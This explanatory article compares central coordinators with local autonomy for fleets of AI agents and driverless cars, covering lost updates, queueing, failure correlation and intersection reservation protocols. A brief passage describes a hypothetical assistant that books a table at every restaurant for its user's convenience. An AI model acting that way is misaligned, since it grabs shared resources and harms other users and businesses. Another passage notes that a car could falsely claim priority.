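# Central coordinators and local autonomy in fleets of AI agents

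## What a coordinator does, and how to compare it with local autonomy

An AI agent is a computer system that observes its surroundings, chooses what to do and does it without a person approving every step. Driverless taxis are agents, and so are language models that edit files and send email. A fleet is many agents acting at the same time in a shared space or on shared resources, under one owner or several. There are two basic ways to keep them from interfering with each other. One is a coordinator, a party outside the agents that can track their state and plan for them, permit their actions or stop them. The other is local autonomy, in which each agent decides from its own observations and rules, with or without messages to the others. Transport engineers have long experience with both, and since 2025 researchers have tested teams of language-model agents under both.

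Suppose two people ask their AI assistants to book a table at the same restaurant for eight o'clock. Both assistants open the booking sheet and see that table 5 is free. Each enters its own user's name and saves the sheet. The later save overwrites the earlier one, so one user loses the reservation. Database engineers call this a lost update. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the same problem with two coding agents that edit one file, and explain why language models are prone to it. The write itself takes milliseconds, but a model may think for minutes between reading and writing, which gives other agents time to change what it read.

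The assistants can also cause trouble without overwriting anything. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so its user can decide later. If every assistant did this, the restaurants would be fully booked but mostly empty.

Better agents would not necessarily prevent this. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran two agents on a live cluster of servers. One had to repair every service that was running a faulty version of a program, and the other had to make a test copy of one of those services. The repairing agent listed the services before the copy existed, and the copying agent read its service before the repair. Neither reasoned badly and both reported success, but the copy still had the faulty version. On ten pairs of tasks designed to conflict, uncoordinated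 agents produced a correct result in only 13% of trials. This figure does not measure how often agents conflict in ordinary work.

### Four powers

"Coordinator" can mean a party that sees the agents' state, plans for them, grants permission or intervenes. An agent's state is whatever one must know to predict its next moves, such as its position, speed, plan or progress on a task. In the restaurant town, a website that shows all bookings live only sees the state. A host plans by assigning every group a table and an hour. A booking system grants permission by accepting or refusing each request, and doesn't need to plan who sits where. A manager intervenes by canceling the bookings of people who hold six tables.

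Existing software combines these powers in many ways. *Claude Code*, Anthropic's coding tool, can run a team of agents and instruct them to work on separate sets of files, as Lyu and colleagues note. This gives the agents a plan, but the instruction alone does not stop them from working on other files. The system in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) grants or refuses permission to save edits but does not plan them. It tracks which version of each file an agent has read, and if the agent tries to save a change based on an outdated version, the system rejects the save and returns the current state. A coordinator can also grant permission without observing what it controls, as a traffic light on a fixed timer does.

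Planning and intervening are also separate functions. In a centralized team of language-model agents, the planner is usually another agent, the orchestrator, which assigns work and checks results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) lists, as one design choice for an orchestrator, whether it can override the agents below it.

In Lyu and colleagues' system, *CoAgent*, the coordinator's power depends on the action. Agents can make most changes without waiting, and the system notifies an agent when someone changes something it relied on. The agent judges whether the change matters and repairs its own work if needed. If two changes landed in the wrong order, the system undoes and reorders them itself. Payments and outgoing mail can't be undone, so before either, an agent must wait for clearance until every agent ahead of it in a preset order has finished.

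I would expect most confusion about "central control" to come from treating these as one package.

An agent that only receives notices from a coordinator can keep working when the notices stop, whereas an agent that needs permission for every step cannot. Being able to communicate with an agent also does not give a coordinator authority over it. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) treats communication and authority as separate relations, each of which designers have to set up for every agent.

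### Four arrangements

Independent agents exchange no messages. Each acts on what it observes and on its own rules, which may include a convention such as driving on the right. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, a program joins the agents' answers at the end but does not compare or correct them.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several ways for agents to coordinate without a manager: they can bid for tasks, pass information from neighbor to neighbor, reach agreement in small groups, or leave traces in a shared space for others to read. If each of a thousand agents has to reach every other, they need 499,500 links, compared with 1,000 if each connects only to a coordinator. Vehicles usually need to hear only from those nearby, so the difference is much smaller for them.

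A central coordinator is a single outside party that all the agents deal with. The *Guide* credits this design with clear accountability and easy debugging, since all decisions happen in one place. Centralizing decisions also causes the design's drawbacks. The coordinator has to hold the state of the whole fleet, it becomes a bottleneck under load, and its confusion spreads to every agent.

Federated and layered designs fall between central coordination and full local autonomy. In a federated design, several coordinators each manage their own agents and exchange only the data they need to prevent conflicts. Two booking sites that sell tables at the same restaurants, for example, could share which tables are taken without revealing who booked them. A layered design arranges coordinators in levels, or has a central one set broad limits and leaves the details to the agents. Sifakis favors some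 form of hierarchy for large systems, arguing that a single center scales badly and responds slowly, while full decentralization makes the whole system's behavior hard to predict.

Fleets can combine central coordination and local autonomy to different degrees. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (Peng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) puts the two at opposite ends of a scale from 0 to 1. At 0 a centrally run team gets the whole task, and at 1 a self-organizing team does. In between, a program splits the task into pieces and assigns each to one of the teams by a weighted random draw. At both 0.25 and 0.75, each piece has an even chance of going to either team, but the pieces are larger at 0.75, which leaves the agents more to decide.

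### Throughput and delay

Throughput is the number of vehicles, flights, trains or tasks completed per unit of time. Delay is how much longer an agent takes than it would if it had the space to itself. An arrangement can improve one and worsen the other.

Suppose agents need a record for two minutes each on average, one at a time. The record can then serve at most 30 agents an hour. If agents turn up at random and the time each one takes also varies at random, the simplest model in queueing theory gives

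average wait = u / (1 − u) × average time per use,

where u is demand as a share of capacity. At half of capacity, 15 agents an hour get through and the average wait is two minutes. At 90% it is 27 agents an hour and eighteen minutes. At 99% throughput has barely risen further, but the wait is more than three hours. Random arrivals come in clumps. When the record is idle half the time, a clump clears before the next one forms; near capacity there is hardly any idle time in which to clear it, and nobody can save up the idle minutes of an earlier lull.

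Much of the benefit a planning coordinator can offer comes from spacing out arrivals. If the agents keep to their times, a resource can run close to capacity with little waiting. But a coordinator that must answer every request has a queue of its own, and the same formula applies to it.

Throughput should count only correct work. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, uncoordinated pairs of agents finished about 1.5 times as fast as agents working in turn, but mostly got the wrong result. Locks, which make an agent wait while another is using a record, eliminated most of the errors but also nearly all of the speed gain, leaving agents only 1.04 times as fast as those working in turn. With locks, agents often blocked each other, and one had to start again. With *CoAgent*'s notices and repairs, agents were 1.4 times as fast as those working in turn, with correctness about 5% lower.

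### Who learns what, and for how long

The privacy of an arrangement depends on who receives data about an agent, what they can infer from it, and how long they keep it. A central coordinator that plans for a whole fleet tends to have the most information. The restaurant town's booking system records where everyone eats and with how many companions. Direct messages between agents do not automatically reveal less, since an assistant might announce its plan to a thousand others, perhaps with a thousand different owners. However, no single recipient needs to have complete information about the fleet.

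How long a coordinator keeps data matters separately. A car's position helps prevent a collision for a few seconds, but a year of stored positions shows where its passenger lives, works and sees a doctor. Some powers also require the coordinator to store data. For instance, *CoAgent* saves a copy of a database's contents before letting an agent delete the database, so that it can undo the deletion, and clears the copy once the agent's work is final. A coordinator that only had to refuse the deletion would not need the contents.

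### Single points of failure

A single point of failure is a component whose loss stops or degrades the whole fleet. In a fleet of a thousand agents that are each down 0.1% of the time, independently of one another, an average of one agent is down at any moment. The whole fleet is up more than a third of the time, and five or more agents are down together only about 0.4% of the time. If the agents never failed themselves but all needed one coordinator that was down 0.1% of the time, all thousand would stop for a total of 8 hours and 46 minutes a year.

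Both fleets lose 8,760 agent-hours a year. In the fleet with independent faults, the other 999 agents can usually take over the missing one's work or go around it. When the coordinator fails, no agents are available to take over, and stopped agents may block the space for everyone else. The length of each outage also matters. *Service Reliability Mathematics* (Osmani, 2025) contrasts a single eight-hour outage with 480 one-minute outages, which add up to the same downtime. The one-minute outages might barely affect a fleet that can safely pause for that long.

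If the agents can fail too, their availability is multiplied by the coordinator's. When an agent and the coordinator it needs each work 99.9% of the time, the agent is useful about 99.8% of the time. Google engineers therefore use a rule of thumb that *The Calculus of Service Availability* (Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues, 2017) calls the "rule of the extra 9". A component that a service cannot do without should fail about a tenth as often as the service is allowed to. Under this rule, a fleet that must work 99.9% of the time should have a coordinator that works 99.99% of the time, which allows at most 53 minutes of downtime a year.

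The alternative is to make agents depend less on the coordinator. *Availability with dependencies*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, distinguishes hard dependencies, which a system cannot function without, from soft ones, which it can do without for a while. Which kind the coordinator is depends on the agent's fallback, meaning what the agent does when the coordinator is silent, slow or wrong. Treynor and colleagues describe two opposite choices. A building's exit door fails open, letting people out when the badge reader loses power, while a bank vault fails closed and stays locked. An agent might combine the two by following its last instructions until they are out of date and then stopping.

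Stopping only helps if it leads to a safe state, which an agent can enter without help and remain in without causing harm. A parked car is normally in a safe state, but an aircraft in flight has to land first. A software agent that pauses before a payment is probably safe, but one that pauses while holding a lock blocks other agents that need it. Fallbacks also have to handle a coordinator that is running but wrong. This is harder to notice than a coordinator that has stopped responding, and the availability figures above don't include it.

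### Backups and common causes

A second coordinator looks like an easy remedy. If each of two is down 0.1% of the time, and independently, both are down one millionth of the time, or 32 seconds a year. A figure that small depends on the independence. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula for two components that fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂:

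P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. They use it for errors by language models, but it holds for any two components that either work or fail. For the pair of coordinators it gives:

| Correlation between failures | Both down, per year |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 32 seconds |
| 0.01 | 6 minutes |
| 0.1 | 53 minutes |
| 1 | 8 hours 46 minutes |

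With a correlation of 0.1, the backup still avoids about 90% of the downtime of a single coordinator, but both are down at the same time for about a hundred times as long as they would be if their failures were independent. The usual reason for correlation is a common-cause failure, one fault that disables several components at once, such as a coordinator and its backup. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Common-Cause Failure Database and Analysis System* (2007) uses a stricter definition to count such events at power plants. Two or more components must fail or be degraded, close enough in time to put the plant's safety function in doubt. The failures must have a single shared cause and a mechanism that couples them, and they must fall within the boundaries that analysts have set for each component. Treynor and colleagues warn that distance is a poor guide to independence. Two copies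 of the same program on different continents still contain the same bugs and will fail on the same input.

Local autonomy is exposed to this as well, because independent failure among the thousand agents was only an assumption in the calculation. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on a multiple-choice test. When two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with about a third if they had picked at random. More accurate models made more similar errors. Mixing models from different developers may help less than hoped. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but reduced the share of false claims that both accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Agents that all run the same model presumably share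 even more errors. Such a fleet could have no coordinator and an average of one agent down, and still lose all thousand agents in the same hour because of one bad update.

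## Intersections run by a manager

Cars arriving at an intersection from different directions need the same patch of road for a second or two each. In *Multiagent Traffic Management* (2004), Dresner and Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, proposed putting a computer called an intersection manager at each crossing. Driverless cars would reserve their passage with it by radio. They would drive themselves and need the manager's permission only to cross. Dresner and Stone decided against a central computer that would drive every car because the communication and control equipment would cost too much.

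*A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management* (Dresner and Stone, 2008) extended the system to cars that turn. In this version, the manager also tells each car how to accelerate inside the intersection.

### How a reservation works

1. An approaching car sends a request. It states when and how fast the car will arrive, where it is heading, how big it is and how hard it can accelerate and brake.
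2. The manager treats the intersection as a grid of square tiles. It simulates the car's path across the grid in small time steps and notes which tiles the car would occupy at each step, plus a safety margin.
3. If another car has already reserved one of those tiles for the same moment, the manager rejects the request. Otherwise it reserves all of them and sends a confirmation.
4. A rejected car slows down and asks again. No car may enter without a confirmation, and a car that can't keep its reservation cancels it and starts over.

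Suppose two roads with one lane each way cross, traffic keeps right, and four tiles of 5 by 5 meters cover the intersection. Every car is 5 meters long and drives at 10 meters per second. A car then occupies each tile on its path for one second, from the moment its front bumper enters until its rear bumper leaves. Leaving out the safety margins, the manager's book might look like this:

| Request | First tile | Second tile | Answer |
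| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, northbound | southeast, 10.0–11.0 s | northeast, 10.5–11.5 s | confirmed |
| B, westbound | northeast, 11.0–12.0 s | northwest, 11.5–12.5 s | rejected |
| C, southbound | northwest, 10.0–11.0 s | southwest, 10.5–11.5 s | confirmed |
| B again, at 9 m/s | northeast, 11.6–12.7 s | northwest, 12.1–13.2 s | confirmed |

A and B both need the northeast tile between 11.0 and 11.5 seconds. B is still 50 meters away when the manager rejects its request, so it only has to slow down slightly, losing about 0.7 seconds, to arrive after A has left. C crosses at the same time as A because the two never need the same tile. If the whole intersection were a single tile, C would have to wait until A had left.

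Dresner and Stone's manager handles requests first-come, first-served. It grants any request for space that is still free and never revokes a reservation to make room for a later request. In 2008 they added two rules to make this work in heavy traffic. The first makes a rejected car wait up to half a second before asking again, with a shorter wait the closer it is to the intersection. The second protects the car at the front of a lane, because cars behind it may expect to speed up soon and reserve the tiles it needs. After rejecting one car, the manager also rejects those farther back in the same lane until the first car has a reservation.

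A lost message delays a car but can't cause a collision, since a car that receives no confirmation stays out of the intersection. The messages also carry the car's identification number, so a manager that stored them would have a record of which cars crossed and when.

### What "two to three hundred times better" measures

In 2004 Dresner and Stone reported that their system, measured by delay, could perform "two to three hundred times better than traffic lights". They simulated an area 400 meters square in steps of a fiftieth of a second, with one to six lanes in each direction. Cars appeared at random, drove at the speed limit and went straight across without changing speed inside the intersection.

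With a light on a 20-second cycle, the average car lost between 5.4 and 5.8 seconds. With reservations, it lost between 0.016 and 0.031 seconds. The delay with the light was about 175 to 365 times as long, depending on the number of lanes, and reservations saved the average car about five and a half seconds.

The ratio is so large because traffic was light. The settings work out at one car every 20 seconds from each direction, so cars rarely met, and a car with a reservation almost never had to slow down. A light on a fixed cycle delays cars even when the crossing road is empty. Dresner and Stone derived a minimum for this. If a cycle lasts P seconds and the light is green for a share α of it, then a share 1 − α of the cars meet a red light and wait for half of it on average:

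average delay ≥ ½ (1 − α)² P

For a 20-second cycle that is green half the time, the minimum average delay is 2.5 seconds, and braking and accelerating add to it. As traffic thins out, the light's delay stays above this minimum while the reservation system's delay approaches zero, so the ratio of the light's delay to the system's grows without limit. If the reservation delay fell from 0.02 to 0.002 seconds, the ratio would grow tenfold, but each car would save less than a fiftieth of a second.

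A ratio of delays doesn't show how many cars can cross per hour. Dresner and Stone's 2004 claims about capacity favored the reservation system but were only qualitative. With one lane each way and the heaviest traffic they generated, every traffic light they tried was past its capacity, while a reservation system with four tiles still delayed the average car by less than a tenth of a second.

With a single tile, traffic could come to a stop. A car that had slowed down to wait for a reservation crossed slowly and held the tile for longer, which made the next car slow down even more. Adding tiles didn't always help. On roads with two lanes each way, a grid of nine tiles did worse than a grid of four, because cars going in opposite directions competed for the middle row.

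The 2008 simulations were more realistic. They had three lanes in each direction, a speed limit of 25 meters per second and a grid of 576 tiles. A tenth of the cars turned, and cars could accelerate while crossing. Even in the heavier traffic, the average delay was only 0.35 seconds.

These gains depend on nearly every car taking part. A person can't drive precisely enough to use a slot a fraction of a second long, so Dresner and Stone kept traffic lights for human drivers and let driverless cars with a reservation cross on red. When many drivers were human, this reduced delays only modestly. When only 5% of drivers were human, the manager could give green to one lane at a time and leave most of the intersection to the driverless cars. The average delay dropped sharply, but the human drivers waited longer than at an ordinary light unless traffic was heavy.

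### Capacity and batching

A traffic light is also a central coordinator, one that gives a whole lane permission to cross for many seconds at a time. Dresner and Stone's manager can imitate a traffic light by answering each request with the next time that lane's light would be green. Their experiments therefore compare a less precise central coordinator with a more precise one. They show how much precision helps, but they are weak evidence about centralization itself, which would need a comparison with intersections that have no manager.

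How much capacity precision adds depends on the order in which the manager lets cars through. Tachet, Santi and colleagues (2016) analyzed this mathematically for two crossing single-lane roads in *Revisiting Street Intersections Using Slot-Based Systems*. A car can safely follow another from its own road more closely than it can follow one that has just crossed its path, so each switch between roads adds a delay, about 1.5 seconds in their scenario. A first-come, first-served order switches often, and its capacity was only marginally higher than that of a traffic light on a fixed cycle.

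With batching, the manager switches between roads less often. It collects requests for a short time, lets all the cars from one road through, and then lets through all those from the other. As the batches grow, capacity approaches that of a road without an intersection, which is twice that of the traffic light. The traffic light also lets cars through in batches, which helps it in heavy traffic, but each switch wastes five to eight seconds.

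Average delays, in seconds, show a different pattern from capacity:

| Cars arriving per second | Traffic light | First-come, first-served | Batching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 5.45 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.4 | 10.13 | 2.12 | 1.63 |
| 0.49 | 99.76 | 5.06 | 2.57 |

In the last row, first-come, first-served cuts delay to a twentieth of the traffic light's with hardly any more capacity. The light is almost saturated there, so a little spare capacity removes most of the wait. A large cut in delay therefore doesn't imply a large gain in throughput.

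Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cyclic Modulation Control of Multi-Conflict Connected Automated Traffic*, give a simple formula for the effect of batching. If two roads take turns sending groups of N cars, the number that can cross per second is

q(N) = 1 / (τ_f + (τ_c − τ_f)/N + l/v),

where τ_f is the time gap behind a car from the same road, τ_c is the gap behind a car from the other road, and l/v is the time a car takes to travel its own length. Waiting for a group to form costs each car, on average, (N − 1)/2 times the interval between arrivals on its road. Pu and colleagues used gaps of one and two seconds and 4.5-meter cars at 18 meters per second. If a car arrives on each road every three seconds, this gives:

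| Cars per group | Capacity, cars per hour | Average wait for the group to form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,600 | 0 s |
| 2 | 2,057 | 1.5 s |
| 5 | 2,483 | 6 s |
| 10 | 2,667 | 13.5 s |

The intersection can handle at most 2,880 cars an hour, however large the groups. The two roads together bring 2,400, which is more than it can handle if they alternate car by car. Groups of five are the smallest that leave any spare capacity, and larger groups mostly add waiting. First-come, first-served could not handle this traffic. When cars arrive at random from two equally busy roads, about half of them come from a different road than the car before, which gives the same capacity as groups of two.

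Pu and colleagues' method, cyclic modulation, chooses the sizes and timing of the groups by solving an optimization problem, then repeats the pattern. They simulated it with driverless cars only. At a single crossing point, capacity was about 80% higher than with rhythmic control, an earlier method that alternates car by car. At a four-way intersection, capacity was more than 50% higher than with traffic lights, or 35% to 55% higher where turning cars shared lanes with cars going straight. At a few levels of demand, the lights did slightly better. They did not compare cyclic modulation with first-come, first-served reservations, so the results don't show how much it would improve on Dresner and Stone's manager.

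### When reservations do worse than traffic lights

A first-come, first-served rule ignores how much one car's crossing delays the others, even though it seems fair. Levin, Boyles and Patel constructed road networks in which this omission makes reservations worse than traffic lights (*Paradoxes of reservation-based intersection controls in traffic networks*, 2016).

In the simplest, a main road with three lanes crosses a local road with one. In six seconds the intersection can pass six cars from the main road, or two from the local road, or three and one. During each of the first two six-second steps, six cars arrive on the main road and two on the local road, and after that no more come. A light can let the main road go first:

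| Step | With a traffic light | With reservations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6 main | 3 main, 1 local |
| 2 | 6 main | 3 main, 1 local |
| 3 | 2 local | 3 main, 1 local |
| 4 | 2 local | 3 main, 1 local |
| Total delay | 48 s | 96 s |

With the light, only the four local cars wait, for 12 seconds each. With reservations, the manager serves the car that has waited longest, so the two roads share every step. Eight cars then wait 6 seconds and four wait 12, which doubles the total delay. Throughput is the same, since both arrangements clear all 16 cars in four steps. Each local car that crosses takes up room that three cars on the main road could have used.

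Reservations can also break up a "green wave", in which a series of lights lets a group of cars through without stopping. In Levin and colleagues' second network, two cars on a long, empty side road know their arrival time early and book first. Six cars on the main road can only book after passing the previous intersection, and by then the side-road cars have taken the slot. Total delay is 36 seconds, compared with 12 when traffic lights hold the side road back.

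In the third network, 1,800 cars an hour leave A for D. At a fork, drivers choose between a main road, which takes 80 seconds and can carry 2,400 cars an hour, and a local road, which takes 60 seconds but can carry only 1,200. The roads meet again at an intersection, where a light gives the main road 60 seconds of green and then the local road 10. The formula for a light's minimum delay gives an average wait of about 26 seconds on the local road. That route therefore takes 86 seconds and the main road about 81, so all drivers take the main road and traffic flows.

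Now a reservation manager replaces the light. Without the long wait, the local road takes little more than 60 seconds, so every driver chooses it. But it fits only 1,200 cars an hour, so a queue forms before the fork and grows by 600 cars an hour. After one hour, a car that joins the queue has to wait half an hour. Drivers wait before the fork, and when they reach it the local road is still 20 seconds faster, so nobody switches to the main road. This is an example of selfish route choice, where drivers each pick the quickest route for themselves and together slow everyone down.

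The manager at the intersection would not detect a problem because both roads leading to it are flowing freely. To prevent the queue, it would have to delay or charge cars from the local road even when no other car needed to cross. A coordinator that tracks only one intersection has no reason to do that.

Levin and colleagues then simulated parts of the road network of Austin, Texas. The average travel times, in minutes per car, went both ways:

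| Part of the network | Share of expected demand | Existing control | Reservations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lamar and 38th Street, five sets of lights | 100% | 26.4 | 32.5 |
| Interstate 35, on- and off-ramps without lights | 70% | 5.4 | 15.6 |
| Downtown, 546 intersections | 100% | 15.5 | 7.5 |

Downtown, most crossing roads are of similar size and drivers have many parallel routes, so neither problem did much harm, and reservations halved travel times. On the freeway, cars that merged by ordinary rules, with no coordinator, took about a third as long as they did under the manager. Levin and colleagues were unsure why, but suggested that cars in the freeway's three lanes could submit more requests than cars in a ramp's single lane and crowded them out.

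Since a manager can imitate any traffic light, it never has to do worse than one. The losses at the main road and in the green wave come from the first-come, first-served rule, and a manager with a better rule could avoid them. The route-choice problem is harder because detecting it requires information about the whole network.

### A language model as manager

*LIDSA* (Lakas, Ferrag and Debbah, 2026) uses a language model to decide who goes first. Given a description of the leading car on each approach and the queue behind it, the model assigns each approach the role of going, yielding, or sharing the crossing at reduced speed. A conventional program turns these roles into speeds for individual cars, and another slows any car that is about to enter a tile occupied by a conflicting car.

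A call to the model takes about 1.6 seconds, which is too slow to steer traffic directly. The system therefore considers cars from 400 meters away and reuses the model's earlier answers in similar situations. In medium traffic it could reuse an answer 99% of the time.

Lakas and colleagues simulated a single isolated intersection and compared LIDSA with several other controllers, among them a light on a fixed cycle and a reservation manager of Dresner and Stone's type. The average delays, in seconds per car, were:

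| Demand as a share of capacity | Traffic light | Reservations | LIDSA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24% | 25.1 | 15.1 | 10.5 |
| 63% | 203.7 | 87.2 | 22.2 |
| 94% | 360.4 | 287.0 | 261.7 |

LIDSA had less delay at every level, but the language model may not be the reason. The reservation manager accepted requests only from cars within 60 meters, which at 50 kilometers an hour leaves them about four seconds to adjust. LIDSA had nearly seven times that distance. The model also followed a fixed order of rules: emergency vehicles first, then relief for two equally crowded roads, then priority, waiting time and queues. A conventional program could apply the same rules, but Lakas and colleagues did not test one.

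In the first row, the light caused only 1.7 times as much delay as reservations, whereas the 2004 ratio was in the hundreds. Traffic was almost the same in both simulations, about 720 cars an hour in total, but the setups differ in many ways, including turning cars, buses and the length of the light's cycle. Even so, the 2004 ratio is evidently specific to its simulation and shouldn't be used to describe reservation systems in general.

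### A car that breaks down in the intersection

A reservation system is efficient because it lets cars narrowly miss each other. While crossing, Dresner and Stone's cars rely on their reservations and ignore other vehicles that their sensors detect, since a correctly timed near miss looks just like an imminent collision. In 2008 Dresner and Stone tested what happens when a car suddenly stops inside the intersection.

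They picked a random point in a busy intersection, drew two lines through it and made the first car to cross either line stop dead. Any car that hit a stopped car stopped as well. After 60 seconds, the average number of crashed cars, including the one that had broken down, was:

| The manager's response | 3 lanes each way | 6 lanes each way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Continues to grant reservations | 27.9 | 90.9 |
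| Stops granting them | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Stops granting them and warns all cars | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The manager in the first row, which is running but wrong, is far more dangerous than one that falls silent. Silence is relatively safe because cars stay out of the intersection unless they have a confirmation. The warning is for cars that already have one, which would otherwise still drive in because the manager can't revoke it. A warned car stops before the intersection if it can. If it is already inside, it starts avoiding other cars again but doesn't brake automatically. Dresner and Stone had first wanted every car to stop at once, but this was unsafe because cars that would have got through safely would then be stuck inside the intersection, in the way of others.

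These results assume that the manager notices the breakdown immediately. Each second of delay did about as much harm as having a fifth of the cars miss the warning, and after five seconds the warning no longer helped much.

Dresner and Stone accept that a single accident could involve more cars than one does today, but they expect far fewer accidents, citing an estimate that driver error causes over 95% of them. That argument is reasonable for driver error, but it leaves out errors by the manager. Their tests did not include a manager that reserves the same tile for two cars, and cars that ignore their sensors would have no defense against this error.

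Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations, but Farina, Todisco and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Implementation of Day-3 Cooperative Intersection with Automated Connected Mini-Cars*, built a physical version with four one-tenth-scale cars on a figure-eight track. Each car proposes when and how fast it will cross, the controller replies with the times at which the space is free, and the car adjusts its proposal until the two agree. The cars ran for more than an hour at up to one meter per second without a collision. If a car can't reach an agreement in time, the design calls for all cars to fall back on ordinary right-of-way rules, but the physical version stops every car instead. This happened rarely, and usually because one of the four cars had an empty battery.

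## Intersections where cars settle the order themselves

A reservation manager needs a computer and a radio at every intersection, which is a lot of equipment for an intersection with little traffic. In *Replacing the Stop Sign*, VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone (2008) designed a protocol that needs no roadside equipment. Driverless cars send each other their planned crossing times, and all use the same rules to determine which car goes first.

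### Claims instead of permissions

Once a car is within 75 meters of the intersection, it repeatedly broadcasts a message called a claim. The claim gives the car's identification number, its lane and turn, when it will enter and leave the intersection, and whether it is stopped at the line. A car that can't keep to its claim cancels it or broadcasts a new one.

A car that has stopped at the line beats every car that is still moving, whether or not their paths cross. Otherwise, two claims conflict only if the paths cross and the times overlap. These rules then pick the winner:

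1. Between two moving cars, the one that would leave the intersection first wins.
2. Between two stopped cars, the one on the right wins.
3. If neither is on the right, a car going straight beats one that is turning.
4. If there is still no winner, the lower identification number wins.

A car may enter only if no other claim beats its own and it has been broadcasting that claim for at least 0.4 seconds.

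Suppose car A claims the intersection from 10.0 to 11.5 seconds, and car B, whose path crosses A's, would otherwise claim it from 10.8 to 12.0. A would leave first, so B claims a slot starting at 11.5 seconds instead. Now a faster car, C, claims 10.2 to 11.2 across A's path. C would leave before A, so A loses its slot, although it claimed first. Dresner and Stone's manager would have let A keep it.

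VanMiddlesworth and colleagues simulated two crossing roads with one lane each way. The average car lost at least 3 seconds at a four-way stop sign, since it had to stop even when the roads were empty, and about 18 seconds at a traffic light. The light gave each of the four directions 10 seconds of green and 3 of yellow in turn. The formula for a light's minimum delay gives 17 seconds for this cycle, so cars spent nearly all of the 18 seconds waiting for a green light rather than for other cars. With claims, the delay was close to zero up to 0.2 cars per second, or 720 an hour, from all directions together.

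The stop sign could handle at most 0.35 cars per second, but the limit for the claims is less clear. In the longer version of the paper, traffic starts to back up at about 0.4 cars per second (1,440 an hour). In the short version of *Replacing the Stop Sign*, from the same year, the limit is about 0.7 (2,520 an hour), and neither version explains the difference. The claims could therefore handle anywhere from slightly more traffic than a stop sign to twice as much.

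The protocol is limited in heavy traffic because stopped cars take precedence over approaching ones. A car is nearly always waiting at the line, so every approaching car has to give up its claim and stop too. The protocol then works like a stop sign, except that cars whose paths don't cross can go together. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues recommend a managed intersection for such traffic, but they tested their protocol only against a stop sign and a traffic light, not against a reservation manager.

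### What the cars have to agree on

A manager keeps a single record, so there is only one answer to who goes next. With claims, each car works out the answer for itself, and the answers have to match. The cars need clocks that agree, the same list of which paths cross, and a rule for ties that always produces a winner. They use identification numbers to break ties because "the car on the right goes first" doesn't always produce one. If four cars stop at the same moment, each has another on its right, and none may go.

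The protocol also depends on cars making honest claims. A car has little reason to lie about its lane or exit time, because doing so risks a collision. But a moving car that pretends to have stopped takes priority over every other moving car, and nothing in the protocol prevents this. VanMiddlesworth and colleagues suggest random checks and penalties, much as police catch some of the drivers who run red lights. They also assume digital signatures, which keep a car from using another car's number. However, anyone in radio range can use the number to record which car passed.

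### When messages get lost

Under the claim protocol, a car that receives no messages from other cars proceeds as if none are coming, so lost messages can cause collisions. With a reservation manager, a car that receives no reply stays out of the intersection.

VanMiddlesworth and colleagues tested this at 0.3 cars per second, with 400 half-hour simulations planned for each rate of message loss. When fewer than 40% of messages were lost, the system behaved normally. At 40% to 60%, five of 1,200 simulations ended in collisions, or about one every five days at a single intersection. At 70%, seven of 200 did. The simulations below 40% add up to only about a month of traffic, too little to rule out rarer collisions.

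The protocol is this tolerant because it repeats each message. If each copy is lost independently with probability p, all n copies are lost with probability pⁿ. Methods that need fresh data from every car at every moment don't have this protection. Chamideh (2021) examined two such methods in *Safe and Robust Autonomous Intersection Management Methods*, a thesis at Lund University in Sweden. In the parallel method, all cars plan at once, each predicting the movements of the others over the next ten seconds. In the sequential method, they plan one after another, and each looks for a time when no car that planned before it will be in the intersection.

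Chamideh assumed that 2.5% of messages are lost, a rate that other researchers had measured for direct radio links between vehicles. At that rate, the chance that n different messages all arrive is 0.975ⁿ, which is 78% for 10 messages, 60% for 20 and 36% for 40. At 300 cars an hour per lane, every car had all the data it needed in 62% of time steps with the parallel method and 41% with the sequential one. In heavy traffic, cars almost never all had the data they needed. These figures measure how often the data was complete, not how often cars collided. When a message is missing, a car using the sequential method can't plan at all. A car using the parallel method still plans, but only around the cars it knows about, which is more dangerous.

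Cars can also be designed to wait when they receive no message. In Huang's *Analysis of Vehicle-to-Vehicle Protocol Design for Distributed Intersection Management* (2025), a thesis at National Taiwan University, the car that could arrive earliest goes first. Each of the others may enter a part of the intersection only after receiving word that every car ahead of it in the order has left that part. Losing half of all messages raised the average delay only from 49.7 to 51.5 seconds. When about 60% of messages were lost, some cars began to stall permanently, and the share of simulations with a stalled car rose steeply between 65% and 75% loss.

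The threshold exists because a car broadcasts for only two seconds after it leaves, sending about 20 more messages. Another car that misses all of them may wait forever. The chance of missing them all is one in a million at 50% loss, one in 27,000 at 60% and one in 300 at 75%. Each simulation has about 70 cars, which makes about 2,400 pairs in which this could happen, though not all of them cross paths.

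VanMiddlesworth and colleagues' protocol fails open, letting cars through when something goes wrong, while Huang's fails closed and holds them back. In return, Huang's protocol needs more information. Every car knows the route and earliest arrival time of all the others from the start, and the simulation never loses this list. The protocol would not account for a car missing from the list, so only the collision avoidance that Huang assumes in every car could prevent a crash.

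Both protocols also depend on message losses being independent. A truck between two cars might block every message they send each other, and then repeating a message 20 times is no better than sending it once.

### Central and decentralized control in the same test

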